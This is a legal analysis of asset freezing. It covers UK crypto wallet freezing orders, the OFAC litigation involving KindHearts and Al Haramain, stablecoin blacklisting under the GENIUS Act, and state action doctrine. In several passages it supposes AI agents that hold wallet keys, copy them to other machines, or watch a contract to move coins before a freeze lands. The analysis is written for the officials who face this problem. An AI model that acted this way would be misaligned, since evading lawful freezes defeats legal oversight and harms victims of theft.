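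The main objection is the demand on court time. If each of last year's 2,653 orders had needed an extra half-hour hearing, the courts would have needed about 1,330 more hours, or about 265 five-hour court days. That is a real burden on courts that struggled to find one day for Mileage Reclaim, but it seems modest for a power used to freeze £277 million.

### Crypto wallets, and wallets run by an agent

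AFOs cover money in accounts, so Parliament used the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 to add matching powers over crypto. These came fully into force in April 2024 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and in November 2024 in Scotland. Crypto wallet freezing orders, now part of the Proceeds of Crime Act, use the same suspicion test, ground for withholding notice and kinds of exclusions as AFOs. The wallet freezing provisions set no minimum sum. A court can extend the two-year limit to three years if investigators are waiting for evidence from abroad.

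The order bars the customer from using the wallet in any way, so an owner could not swap a falling token for a stablecoin without the court's permission. The authorities can apply to convert frozen crypto into money to protect its value, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Note on crypto amendments to POCA* (2023).

The wallet must be administered by a "UK-connected cryptoasset service provider". Barnard explains in *Crypto-wallet freezing orders* that a provider is an exchange or a company that looks after crypto or private keys for customers. The connection to the UK can be slight. A company qualifies if it is acting in the course of business it carries on in the UK, if its terms send disputes to a UK court, or if it keeps any customer data in the UK.

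These rules readily cover an agent that trades through its owner's Coinbase account. In March 2025, HMRC obtained an order from magistrates in Newcastle over about £1.5 million of crypto in a Coinbase-hosted wallet, according to Capital Law's *Cold wallets to court orders*. A similar order on the agent's account would bind the owner, and Coinbase could also stop the agent's transfers once it had a copy. If the suspicion concerns only what the agent did in an isolated portfolio, the officer should ask to freeze that portfolio and tell the court about the rest of the account. Full and frank disclosure would also cover any spending cap, any ordinary explanation for the agent's payments, and whether Coinbase could disconnect the agent instead.

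Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, which let an agent use a key it cannot see, are a harder case. If the company can refuse to sign a transfer, a court would probably treat it as looking after the key for the customer. If a wallet company only supplies software and cannot stop a transfer, there may be no provider under the Act. Before applying, the officer should find out whether the company can stop transfers, because an order against a wallet it cannot control would alert the owner without freezing anything.

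The Act also allows a freeze on money or crypto that a "person" intends to use unlawfully, but an AI agent is not a person. If an agent has earned its coins lawfully and is about to spend them on stolen passwords, but no human or company intends this, this ground does not apply. Officers would instead have to show reasonable grounds to suspect that the coins came from crime.

Courts have used the new orders sparingly, as far as the public record shows. According to Barnard, the first that a UK agency publicized was an SFO order in July 2025 covering just over £11,000, in the investigation of a broadcasting company that reportedly owed £280 million. The authorities seized, restrained or froze £76.2 million of crypto in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Annexes* (2026), but that total includes crypto held under other powers. Edmonds Marshall McMahon's *Victims and Crypto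 Wallet Freezing Orders* describes an order that helped a victim. After a scammer stole 10 million Tether, a stablecoin, the Metropolitan Police froze a wallet at the exchange Kraken holding 87 Ether, and a court released crypto from it to the victim.

A freezing order does not work on a wallet whose key is held only by the owner or the agent, because there is no provider to obey it. Officers can instead search for and seize devices or records that would lead them to the key, then move the coins to a wallet they control. This works if the key is on a laptop in the UK, but not if the only copies are on rented servers in countries that will not help. An agent can also copy its key, so it could still empty the wallet from another machine after officers seize the first. Officers should therefore get legal authority to transfer the coins in advance and be ready to do so as soon as they find a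 key.

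## Blocking by the US Treasury: KindHearts and Al Haramain

OFAC can block an American charity's money on its own officials' decision, whereas a British officer must persuade a magistrate before freezing an account. A blocked charity's first chance to object is a letter to OFAC. Two charities, KindHearts in Ohio and Al Haramain in Oregon, challenged this process in court and won most of their arguments about procedure. KindHearts nevertheless dissolved, and Al Haramain lost its due process claims even though the judges agreed that OFAC had violated its rights.

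### How a block works

President George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13224 after the attacks of September 11, 2001, declaring the national emergency that IEEPA requires. The order listed 27 people and groups. It let the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, add anyone who was controlled by those listed, acted for them, or gave them money or services. It also dispensed with prior notice because the targets could transfer funds instantly.

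When OFAC announces a target's name, every bank or other holder of the target's property in the United States must freeze and report it, so OFAC doesn't have to find the property itself. Nobody may do business with the target, apart from a few exceptions such as legal defense. Together, the freeze and the ban force an American organization to close. A violation can lead to a civil penalty even if it was accidental, and to 20 years in prison if it was willful.

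A block, like a court order, can't stop an AI agent that holds the only key to a wallet. The block forbids Americans to deal with the wallet, but the agent can still send coins to people abroad.

IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, which OFAC defines broadly enough to include an indirect one. KindHearts qualified because its president was a foreign national. Officials would still need some evidence of a foreign interest to block a wallet with no known holder. They could not use IEEPA against an agent that an American company had built, funded and lost control of entirely within the United States.

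In October 2001, the Patriot Act added the words "block during the pendency of an investigation" to IEEPA. A block pending investigation has all the effects of a designation. The amendment sets no minimum for the evidence OFAC needs and no limit on how long the investigation may last. Government lawyers later told a court that OFAC requires "a reasonable basis to suspect" that the target meets the criteria, but the judge could not find that standard in the statute or the executive order.

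A Treasury regulation, 31 C.F.R. 501.807, lets an owner who thinks OFAC made a mistake ask it to reconsider. The owner can submit arguments and evidence and ask for a meeting, which OFAC may refuse. OFAC must reply in writing, but the regulation sets no deadline. By comparison, an ex parte restraining order under the civil forfeiture statute normally expires within 14 days.

### Why OFAC doesn't have to give a warning

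Soon after 2001, two appeals courts held that the Constitution allowed OFAC to block a charity's assets without prior notice or a hearing. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), which concerned an Illinois charity blocked pending investigation, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that either would give an enemy time to move assets out of the country. The D.C. Circuit reached the same conclusion in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), about a Texas charity that OFAC accused of funding Hamas. After blocking Holy Land's assets, OFAC had reopened the case with new evidence and given the charity 31 days to respond, which the court considered adequate.

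KindHearts and Al Haramain argued about what OFAC had to do after the freeze and whether it should have gone to a judge beforehand. Neither charity disputed that OFAC could act without warning, so the Ninth Circuit's remark about asset flight in *Al Haramain* is not a binding ruling.

### KindHearts: 34 months without reasons

Khaled Smaili founded KindHearts in Toledo in January 2002, after OFAC had shut down several Muslim charities. KindHearts raised money for humanitarian aid, asked the Treasury for guidance and adopted its voluntary guidelines for charities. Chief Judge James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio described what happened next in *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009).

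| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 19, 2006 | OFAC blocks all of KindHearts' property, including about $1 million in bank accounts. Federal agents search its office and Smaili's home and take 150 boxes of records and other material. |
| April 24, 2006 | KindHearts' lawyer writes to challenge the block. OFAC doesn't reply. He resigns in May because he cannot get paid. |
| November 29, 2006 | A new lawyer asks for the evidence. OFAC doesn't reply. |
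| May 25, 2007 | OFAC announces that it has provisionally decided to designate KindHearts. It acknowledges the April 2006 letter for the first time. |
| June 25, 2007 | KindHearts sends a 28-page response with 1,369 pages of evidence. OFAC loses it. |
| August 10, 2007 | OFAC agrees to review which of its classified evidence it can release, then reports no progress for 14 months. |
| October 9, 2008 | KindHearts sues. OFAC soon says that it can finish the review within 30 days. |
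| December 12, 2008 | OFAC hands over redacted memos explaining its decisions, about 34 months after the block. |
| March 3, 2009 | OFAC releases $27,040 of the frozen money for lawyers, who had asked for $46,000. |

OFAC sent KindHearts a notice on the day it blocked the charity's assets, stating that it was investigating whether KindHearts was controlled by Hamas, acted for it, supported it or was "otherwise associated" with it. A press release added that KindHearts officials had coordinated with Hamas leaders and given money to affiliated groups. But OFAC did not identify the payments it objected to or estimate how much had gone to Hamas, so KindHearts could not show that a particular recipient was a genuine hospital or school.

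The documents that OFAC sent KindHearts in May 2007 were not much help. Of the 35 exhibits, 20 did not mention KindHearts. They included a background paper on Hamas and court opinions about other charities, and OFAC did not explain how any of them supported its case. OFAC also enclosed a three-page unclassified summary of its secret evidence, but KindHearts still did not know which charges it had to answer. It might have worked them out from its own records, but the government had those. KindHearts received no copies until April 2008. Even then it received copies of only some records, and its officers could not see them without the court's permission.

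### What KindHearts won in 2009

KindHearts argued first that IEEPA was unconstitutional on its face because it does not provide for notice or a hearing. Judge Carr rejected this argument because a facial challenge of this kind succeeds only if the government could never apply the law constitutionally, and nothing in IEEPA prevents OFAC from giving an owner reasons and a hearing. Owners therefore have to challenge each block individually.

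KindHearts won its due process challenge. Carr applied the *Mathews* test and found that all three factors favored the charity, because OFAC had put it out of business, KindHearts could not correct mistakes without knowing the accusations, and OFAC had not explained why it could not have given reasons sooner. He held that OFAC should at least have promptly provided the unclassified evidence behind the block, and that inviting a charity to send a letter and then ignoring the letter for a year was not a hearing. He did not object to OFAC's director deciding the charity's challenge, since agencies may both investigate a case and judge it.

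Carr wrote that the material OFAC had released gave some reason to believe the allegations against KindHearts, but that even a good case would not excuse the delay.

A narrower dispute concerned how much of the blocked money could go to KindHearts' lawyers. They wanted $46,000, less than 5% of the frozen money. OFAC's policy allowed $7,000 for each of two lawyers at each of two stages, or $28,000 in total, and OFAC did not explain why it paid $960 less. It defended the cap by saying that three other charities had spent more than $3 million of blocked money on lawyers, which had angered Congress. Carr held that an owner has no constitutional right to use blocked money for lawyers, and he accepted the cap. But he found OFAC's decision arbitrary, partly because its failure to answer letters had created much of the lawyers' work.

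Carr's most far-reaching ruling was that OFAC had also violated the Fourth Amendment, because the block was a seizure that required probable cause and a warrant. The government argued that blocking fell under the "special needs" exception, which covers measures such as roadblocks and border checks. Carr answered that those measures apply to everyone who passes, while OFAC had singled out KindHearts because it suspected wrongdoing, much as the police would.

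Carr also did not accept that there had been an emergency. OFAC had investigated before it acted, and nothing suggested that KindHearts knew about the investigation or was about to move its money illegally. He doubted that applying to a judge would have taken longer than applying for a wiretap.

The warrant requirement is consistent with the rule that OFAC can act without notice, because a judge can approve a freeze without the owner knowing. The danger that a warned owner will move the money justifies withholding notice, but it does not by itself justify acting without a judge's approval. To freeze assets without a warrant, OFAC has to show that the money would probably be gone before a judge could rule.

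### A remedy that left the money frozen

KindHearts asked Judge Carr to end the block and return its funds. In *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2010), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, he instead gave the government a chance to show probable cause, more than four years late. If it succeeded, he would treat the Fourth Amendment violation as remedied, and the money would stay frozen while OFAC decided whether to designate KindHearts.

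Carr called this remedy unusual and borrowed it from civil forfeiture. The Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind him, had held that the government need not return property it took without proper notice if it can later show probable cause to forfeit it. Carr was also reluctant to release money that might go to a terrorist group.

The government had to show that on February 19, 2006, it had probable cause to believe that KindHearts met the criteria for designation. It could not rely on evidence it found later. Without this limit, an agency could freeze money on a guess and look for a justification over the following years. Even so, an agency that expects to pass this test has little to lose by skipping the warrant. The worst likely result is that it must make the same case to a judge later, and the owner goes without the money until then.

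For the due process violations, Carr asked whether the errors had been harmless, meaning that they made no difference to the outcome. He required the government to prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, since it knew its own reasons and KindHearts did not. The government failed, because KindHearts still could not tell what facts it needed to rebut. Carr sent the matter back to OFAC without lifting the block and proposed a way to handle the secret evidence:

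1. The judge would meet privately with the government to decide which classified evidence KindHearts needed to know about.
2. The government would declassify that evidence or summarize it.
3. If that was impossible or not enough, KindHearts' lawyers would get security clearances and read the evidence without telling their client what it contained.
4. The lawyers would then have a chance to respond, in a closed hearing if necessary.

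The parties settled before trial in January 2012, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen*. KindHearts agreed to dissolve, and the government agreed to remove the charity from its blocking lists and pay $330,000 in legal fees and expenses. The court dismissed the case in July 2014. OFAC never made a final decision to designate KindHearts, and no court appears to have ruled on whether OFAC had probable cause in 2006.

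### Al Haramain: guessing at the charges

The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon ran a prayer house in Ashland and distributed religious books. It shared a name and some leaders with a much larger Saudi charity. On February 18, 2004, federal and state officials searched its office under a warrant related to tax, banking and money-laundering crimes. The next day, OFAC announced that it had blocked the foundation's assets pending investigation. The warrant did not cover the freeze. The government put the blocked assets at about $20,310, but the foundation said this left out $440,000 from the sale of its building.

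For the next seven months, OFAC gave no reasons. The two sides exchanged many documents, but the only item OFAC specifically asked for was a copy of a Koran that the foundation had given to prisoners and others. The foundation had to guess what OFAC suspected. It guessed correctly that OFAC was concerned about a donation of more than $150,000 that the foundation had passed to the Saudi charity for use in Chechnya, but it also guessed, wrongly, that OFAC objected to its distribution of Korans.

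On September 9, 2004, OFAC designated the foundation and issued a press release that mentioned Chechnya. The foundation asked for reconsideration in early 2005 and had received no answer when it sued in August 2007. OFAC designated it again on February 6, 2008, and this time gave three reasons: control by a former president named Al-Aqil, control by a director named Al-Buthe, and support for terrorists as a branch of the worldwide Al Haramain organization.

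The Ninth Circuit upheld the designation in a 2011 opinion, which it amended in February 2012. It found no evidence that Al-Aqil had been involved after he resigned in March 2003, but substantial evidence for the other two reasons. The judges acknowledged that the public evidence was "not overwhelming" and also relied on classified evidence that the foundation had not seen.

The court held that due process requires a timely statement of reasons unless national security prevents it. The press release was not enough, because it came seven months late and covered only one of the three reasons. OFAC argued that the foundation had guessed some of the charges, but the court did not accept guessing as a substitute for notice. It suggested that OFAC might not have time to write out its reasons when it moves very quickly from a block to a designation, but said seven months was ample time for a "terse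 and complete" statement.

OFAC could use classified evidence, but it had to take reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness. It could have provided an unclassified summary, for example, or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the documents. The court accepted that neither would be possible in every case. OFAC objected mainly that these steps would be too much work, which was hard to believe because it had already written a three-page summary for KindHearts.

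### The warrant and the emergency exception

The Ninth Circuit agreed with Carr that OFAC should have obtained a warrant. A block can shut an organization down indefinitely, and OFAC can impose one on almost anyone, so the court saw little resemblance to a brief traffic stop or a workplace drug test. It also noted that OFAC would need few warrants, because few of its targets are in the United States. It sent the case back to the trial judge to decide what remedy the foundation should get, "if any".

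OFAC objected that it often doesn't know where a target's assets are, may discover more of them later, and sometimes has to time a block to match action by foreign governments. The court replied that where these problems arise, OFAC can freeze the assets first under the emergency exception to the warrant requirement, then get a warrant that specifies them.

Under the emergency exception, officials can act without a warrant but still need probable cause. Carr explained that they must have facts showing that a loss is imminent. He cited *Vale v. Louisiana* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that police could not search a house without a warrant merely because someone inside might destroy drugs. By the same reasoning, crypto's ability to move in seconds probably does not create an emergency on its own.

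Suppose coins from a foreign hacking operation reach an American company's exchange account at 9 p.m., and half have left by 10 p.m. If OFAC has probable cause and an executive order covers the hacking, it would have a strong argument for blocking the rest immediately and going to a judge in the morning. That argument would be much weaker if the coins had sat in the account for three weeks while OFAC staff prepared a memo.

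Neither court set a deadline for getting a warrant after a freeze. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court approved keeping a man out of his home for about two hours while police obtained a search warrant. Federal wiretap law, which Carr used as a comparison, gives officials 48 hours to apply to a judge after they start an emergency wiretap. A similar limit would be reasonable for a freeze, and an agency that waits longer without a good explanation risks losing the exception.

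After the government asked for a rehearing, the Ninth Circuit added a footnote limiting the warrant ruling to OFAC's original designation of an American entity located in the United States. The court did not decide whether OFAC needs a warrant for foreign entities, for designations that the President makes by executive order, or for later orders against the same target. It also said that the designation order need not list every detail of every asset.

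The footnote leaves some doubt about whether the Ninth Circuit's ruling covers blocks pending investigation, because it refers to a seizure that results from a designation. OFAC had blocked Al Haramain's money nearly seven months before designating the organization. The court's reasoning applies at least as well to that earlier stage, when OFAC has usually gathered less evidence, and Carr's ruling in *KindHearts* was about a block of this kind. But the government could argue that the Ninth Circuit has not decided the point.

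### Who has to follow these rulings

| Ruling | Courts that must follow it |
|---|---|
| *Global Relief* (2002): no notice needed before a block | Federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin |
| *Holy Land* (2003): no notice needed before a block, and 31 days to answer new evidence was enough | Federal courts in Washington, D.C. |
| *KindHearts* (2009 and 2010): prompt reasons, a real hearing, and a warrant for a block pending investigation | None, because a trial judge's rulings do not bind other judges |
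| *Al Haramain* (2012): timely reasons, steps to offset secret evidence, and a warrant for the original designation of a US entity | Federal courts in nine western states, including California, Oregon and Washington, and in two Pacific territories |

The owner's location affects whether a court must follow *Al Haramain*. A person or company can usually sue a federal agency where they live, where the events took place, or in Washington, D.C. Federal judges in San Francisco must follow the decision, but a company that sues in Toledo can only ask the judge to find it persuasive. Foreign owners with no property or presence in the United States generally can't claim due process rights.

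Courts disagree on whether blocking is a seizure. Trial judges in Washington, D.C., held that it was not in *Holy Land* (2002) and in *Islamic American Relief Agency v. Unidentified FBI Agents* (2005), reasoning that the government does not take ownership of blocked property. As Judge Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio pointed out, this confuses the Fourth Amendment with the Fifth. Ownership matters when an owner claims compensation under the Fifth Amendment for property taken for public use. Under the Fourth Amendment, interfering with possession is enough, and the Supreme Court has treated holding a traveler's luggage for 90 minutes as a seizure. Carr and the Ninth Circuit have the better argument, since it is hard to see why holding luggage for 90 minutes would be a seizure but blocking a bank account for years would not.

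As of late 2026, the Supreme Court has not resolved this disagreement, and no other federal appeals court appears to have adopted or rejected the Ninth Circuit's warrant rule. One reason may be the rule's limits, since most of OFAC's targets are foreign.

The D.C. Circuit has moved closer to the Ninth Circuit's view of what the government must tell owners. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), which concerned a presidential order to sell wind farms, it held that the government must share its unclassified evidence with the owner and let the owner rebut it. In *Fares v. Smith* (2018), a sanctions case, it allowed OFAC to provide summaries of evidence it would not release.

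### A right without a remedy?

Al Haramain proved that OFAC had violated its due process rights by withholding its reasons and by doing nothing to offset the secret evidence. It still lost both claims because the Ninth Circuit found the errors harmless. Unlike Carr, the court put the burden of proof on the charity, which had to show that, with proper notice, it could have and plausibly would have taken steps that prevented the 2008 designation or left it without enough evidence.

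The court had reasons to think that notice would have changed nothing. Al Haramain knew about the Chechnya donation and had already given its explanation. It also could not change the fact that three of its four founders had been senior officials of the Saudi charity. If OFAC could lawfully designate Al Haramain again the next day, canceling the designation would do little except give it a chance to move the money.

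The Ninth Circuit's burden of proof is harder to defend. The judges based their confidence partly on the classified evidence, so Al Haramain had to show that it could have answered accusations it had never read. The government is in a much better position to explain whether an error mattered, because it knows what evidence it has and what would have changed its mind. Carr's standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt may be too strict, but putting an ordinary burden of proof on the government would be fairer than the Ninth Circuit's rule.

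A brief explanation from OFAC might have led Al-Buthe to leave the charity's board. OFAC had designated him personally in 2004 without saying why. He later swore that he had assumed the charity was the problem, and that he would have resigned if he had known OFAC objected to him. His resignation might have ended the freeze if his control of the charity had been OFAC's only ground. The court had reason to be skeptical, because he stayed on the board after OFAC cited his control in 2008. It did not have to decide the question, since the charity's support for terrorists was enough to uphold the designation.

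The harmless error test also doesn't account for the owner's wait, because courts consider only whether the final decision would have been the same. Even if the 2008 designation was correct, the charity had already gone four years without the use of its money, and for most of that time it didn't know all of the charges. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that students suspended without a hearing could recover a dollar in damages even if they deserved the suspension, because denying someone a fair procedure is a wrong in itself. That case was against school officials, however, and the federal government is generally immune from damages unless Congress has agreed to pay them. OFAC can therefore withhold its reasons for years and pay nothing for the due process violation if its final decision holds up.

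The criticism is therefore largely right about Al Haramain's due process claims, although the charity won its warrant claim. OFAC also now has to give timely reasons to American targets who can sue in the western states. Owners can improve their chances by suing earlier. KindHearts sued while OFAC was still deciding whether to designate it, so Carr could pause the designation and order OFAC to explain itself. A judge asked only to set a deadline for OFAC's reasons doesn't have to guess whether a completed case would have ended differently.

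An owner in this position should ask OFAC for its reasons in writing as soon as the block begins, and sue if no answer comes within a few weeks. That requires a lawyer, and many owners could not afford one with all their money frozen. KindHearts was able to do this only because the American Civil Liberties Union joined the case for free, more than two years after the block.

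## Freezes carried out by banks and stablecoin issuers

OFAC doesn't hold the money it blocks, so a bank or another company has to freeze it. These companies also freeze money to obey a court, to help the police, or because their own terms allow it. If an AI agent holds the only key to a wallet, the issuer of a stablecoin in that wallet may be the only company able to stop a transfer, because it doesn't need the key. Whether the owner can raise a due process claim depends on who decided to freeze the money, because the Constitution's due process limits apply to governments and generally don't cover a private company acting on its own.

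### How an issuer disables its tokens

A stablecoin runs on a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. Before carrying out a transfer, the contract checks whether the sender's address is on a blacklist. To freeze an address, the issuer instructs the contract to add it to the list. Tether's code has a function for this named addBlackList, and Circle, which issues USDC, has a similar one, according to BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper*. (BlockSec sells services for avoiding such freezes.) The holder still has the tokens and the key, but the contract rejects any attempt to send the tokens.

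Deciding to freeze a wallet takes longer than carrying out the freeze on the blockchain. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions about every 12 seconds, and Tron, another network that carries Tether, does so about every three. Tether has also required more than one person to sign a freeze, and the first signature can appear on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. An agent that watches the contract could empty its wallet in that interval.

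A stablecoin issuer can freeze only its own tokens. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can disable them at an address. A holder who swaps USDC for ether before the freeze keeps the ether, and the USDC belongs to the other party to the trade. The table shows what would happen to a hypothetical wallet worth $500,000 if Circle froze the address and nobody else acted.

| Holding | Who could stop it | After Circle's freeze |
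|---|---|---|
| $200,000 in USDC | Circle | Cannot move |
| $100,000 in Tether | Tether | Can move until Tether acts |
| $150,000 in ether | Nobody | Can move |
| $50,000 in wrapped bitcoin, a token backed by bitcoin that a custodian holds | The custodian, which may refuse to exchange the token for bitcoin | The token can probably still move |

Officials who want to freeze a wallet that holds both Circle's and Tether's stablecoins should contact the two companies at the same time. If Circle freezes its coins an hour earlier, the holder will know to swap Tether's coins before they are frozen too.

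The blacklist also covers an address's whole balance of a token. If tracing connects only $300,000 of a $500,000 USDC balance to a theft, the contract can't freeze only that part. The parties would need another arrangement, such as letting the owner move the undisputed $200,000 to a new address under supervision. A judge who isn't told this may sign an order for $300,000 that in practice freezes all $500,000.

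### Tether's 962 addresses and Circle's 16

In the 30 days to April 8, 2026, Tether froze 962 addresses holding $228 million, or about $237,000 per address, by BlockSec's count. BlockSec doesn't estimate how many of these freezes were mistakes. Tether's terms let it freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether considers it prudent, and since 2023 it has voluntarily frozen addresses that OFAC adds to its sanctions list. Circle does not appear to publish a total comparable to BlockSec's count for Tether.

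On March 23, 2026, Circle froze the USDC in 16 business wallets without warning the owners, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. The owners included the currency brokers Pepperstone and FXPro and two online casinos. Crypto News Australia's *Circle Faces Backlash After Allegedly Freezing Unrelated Crypto Wallets* reports that the freeze disrupted customer withdrawals and payments to suppliers, and that the businesses had no set period in which to appeal. One of the 16 addresses was a smart contract for moving tokens between blockchains, so freezing it could also affect users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

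ZachXBT, a pseudonymous blockchain investigator, publicized the freeze the next day and argued that a basic check would have shown the wallets to be business accounts. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* reports that by that Wednesday, about two days after the freeze, Circle had released the first wallet, which belonged to the casino Goated.com and held 130,966 USDC. By Saturday it had reportedly released five (Basu, 2026, *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze*). The other 11 had by then been frozen for five days, and there seems to be no public account of when Circle released them.

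Circle's freeze was reportedly connected to a sealed civil case in New York. The seal prevents outsiders from knowing whether the plaintiff had good evidence or whether Circle had to obey a court order. Even legitimate businesses can receive stolen coins. But the seal made it harder for the owners to respond, and the early releases came after a well-known investigator complained publicly. A small business without that attention might have waited longer.

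Nine days after that freeze, on April 1, thieves attacked Drift, a crypto trading platform, and moved between $230 million and $280 million in USDC, depending on the report. This time Circle was criticized for not freezing the funds. The thieves used more than 100 transactions over about six hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*. Circle had time to blacklist an address, but it would have had to decide within hours that the transfers were theft. On April 14 an investor filed a class action in Massachusetts over Circle's failure to act, according to *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a law firm's guide.

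If that lawsuit succeeds, issuers will probably freeze more quickly and on weaker evidence. Victims of a large theft can point to an enormous loss and share legal fees, while a business that loses a few thousand dollars in a five-day freeze usually can't justify suing. An issuer that cares mainly about its own liability would then rather freeze too many wallets than too few.

### What counts as a lawful order under the GENIUS Act

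The main American statute on issuers' freezes is the GENIUS Act of July 2025 (*119th Congress Public Law 27*). Issuers it covers must be technically able to carry out lawful orders and must comply with them. They must also adopt policies to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law, according to a Senate Banking Committee fact sheet issued before the Act passed. Under the fact sheet's description, the technical requirement also applies to foreign issuers whose tokens trade in the United States. Steptoe's *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance* adds that issuers may face stricter duties to identify their customers than they do now.

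The U.S. Congress defined a lawful order as a final and valid order or other requirement under federal law, from a court or from a federal agency using its statutory authority. The order must also:

- require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of stablecoins it issued;
- specify the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity";
- be subject to judicial or administrative review or appeal, as provided by law.

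A list of addresses would satisfy the particularity requirement, but "all wallets used by AI agents" almost certainly would not, because the issuer would have to work out which wallets those were.

The GENIUS Act's review requirement doesn't specify when the review must happen or entitle the owner to reasons. OFAC could argue that its reconsideration procedure satisfies this requirement, even though when KindHearts used that procedure, OFAC took about a year to acknowledge its letter. An order can therefore be lawful under the Act and still violate due process.

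The definition of "lawful order" doesn't give any agency a new power to freeze assets. A Treasury official must still rely on a statute such as IEEPA, and an FBI agent's email without a court order is not a lawful order. Orders from state or British courts fall outside the definition because they do not arise under federal law, though other rules may require the issuer to obey them.

An issuer might argue that a TRO isn't "final" because it is temporary. The better reading is probably that an order is final once it is in force and the issuer has nothing further to wait for, since Congress is unlikely to have excluded the orders that courts use for urgent freezes. An applicant can avoid relying on that reading by having the court bind the issuer directly.

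Burning tokens goes further than freezing them, because the issuer destroys the tokens and can then issue the same amount to somebody else, such as a theft victim. An order to burn and reissue may therefore take the owner's property permanently, so it should have the same safeguards as a forfeiture, even though the GENIUS Act lists burning and freezing together.

Congress gave regulators until July 18, 2026, to write the implementing rules, and the Act takes effect by January 18, 2027, at the latest. Several agencies are responsible for the rules, so anyone drafting an order should check which ones are final at the time and how the issuer's regulator expects the issuer to receive orders. The rules can add detail but cannot remove the statute's requirements of particularity and review.

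### When a private freeze counts as government action

In two 1982 decisions, the Supreme Court explained when the Constitution applies to a private company's conduct. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.*, a fuel supplier sued a Virginia truck stop operator over a debt and swore that the operator might dispose of his property to avoid paying. Based on that statement, a court clerk issued a writ and a sheriff attached some of the property. A judge dismissed the attachment 34 days later because the supplier had not proved the grounds for it.

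The Court held, 5–4, that the truck stop operator could sue the supplier for using an unconstitutional procedure. Such a suit requires that the loss result from a right the state created or a rule it imposed, and that the defendant can fairly be treated as a state actor. The supplier met the second condition because it had acted together with state officials. But the operator could not sue under the Constitution over the supplier's misuse of the Virginia law, because a private party that breaks the state's rules is not carrying out the state's policy.

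*Blum v. Yaretsky* concerned nursing home patients in New York who wanted notice and a hearing before the homes transferred them to cheaper care. The state regulated the homes, paid most of the patients' medical bills, and adjusted its payments after a transfer. The Court nevertheless treated the transfers as private decisions, because doctors had made them on medical grounds. A government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave so much encouragement that the choice was really the government's, and approving the decision afterwards isn't enough.

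In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, was coercion that violated the First Amendment. To identify coercion, lower courts look at the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. *Vullo* was about speech, so it doesn't directly settle a case about frozen money, but a court would probably find these factors useful because the test in *Blum* also depends on coercion.

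#### An informal request to hold an agent's wallet

Suppose an FBI agent emails a stablecoin issuer and asks it to freeze an AI agent's wallet for 72 hours while prosecutors apply for a warrant. *Blum* suggests that the freeze is private action if the issuer examines the tracing evidence, decides that the coins are stolen, and could refuse without adverse consequences. If the email comes from an official who supervises the issuer and mentions its upcoming license review, the freeze is probably government action.

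The hardest case is an issuer that freezes whatever the FBI asks it to, without being threatened and without reviewing the request. The owner could rely on *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules in that case allowed railroads to give workers certain drug and alcohol tests but did not require them. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests and wanted access to the results. An FBI agent who chooses the wallet, sets the length of the hold and plans to use the time to get a warrant is arguably as involved in the freeze as the government was in those tests.

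The government would argue that companies are free to help the police, and that a voluntary freeze is not a seizure. That argument has some merit, and the result would depend on the facts. An official should still assume that the Constitution applies, have probable cause before emailing the issuer, and count the length of the freeze from the moment the issuer acts. Otherwise the government could use informal requests to avoid both the warrant requirement and the time limits on a temporary restraining order.

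#### A binding order

A freeze ordered by a court or agency is government action, even when a bank or stablecoin issuer carries it out. The owner's due process claim is mainly against whoever issued or obtained the order. A company that only obeys the order will usually have a good defense, because it had no choice.

This is also true if a private victim asked for the order. In *Di-Chem*, a company had a court clerk freeze a customer's bank account, and the Constitution applied even though the dispute was between two businesses. So if a New York court did order Circle to freeze the 16 wallets, their owners could challenge the court's procedure, but they probably could not if Circle acted because of a letter from the plaintiff's lawyer.

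#### The issuer's own terms of service

If Tether freezes a wallet on its own judgment, with no official involved, the owner has no due process claim. The duty to be able to freeze tokens doesn't change that, since the nursing homes in *Blum* were heavily regulated and still counted as private. The owner would have to rely on contract or property law. That may be difficult too, because an owner who bought tokens on an exchange may have no contract with Tether, and Tether's terms give it wide discretion.

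Laws that require a company to find and stop suspicious money are harder to classify, because its staff form the suspicion but the law dictates what happens next. In the UK, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime risks prosecution if it processes it without reporting the suspicion and getting the National Crime Agency's consent. The agency has seven working days to respond, and if it refuses, the payment is held for another 31 days, which a court can extend. The bank may also commit an offence by telling the customer about the report. Canada used a much broader version of this arrangement in February 2022.

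### Canada's emergency freeze of 2022

In January 2022, truckers and other protesters against COVID-19 rules began occupying central Ottawa, and blockades followed at several border crossings. On February 14, the federal government used the Emergencies Act for the first time to declare a public order emergency. The next day it issued the *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (Justice Canada, 2022), which required banks, insurers, crowdfunding sites and payment companies to stop dealing with any "designated person".

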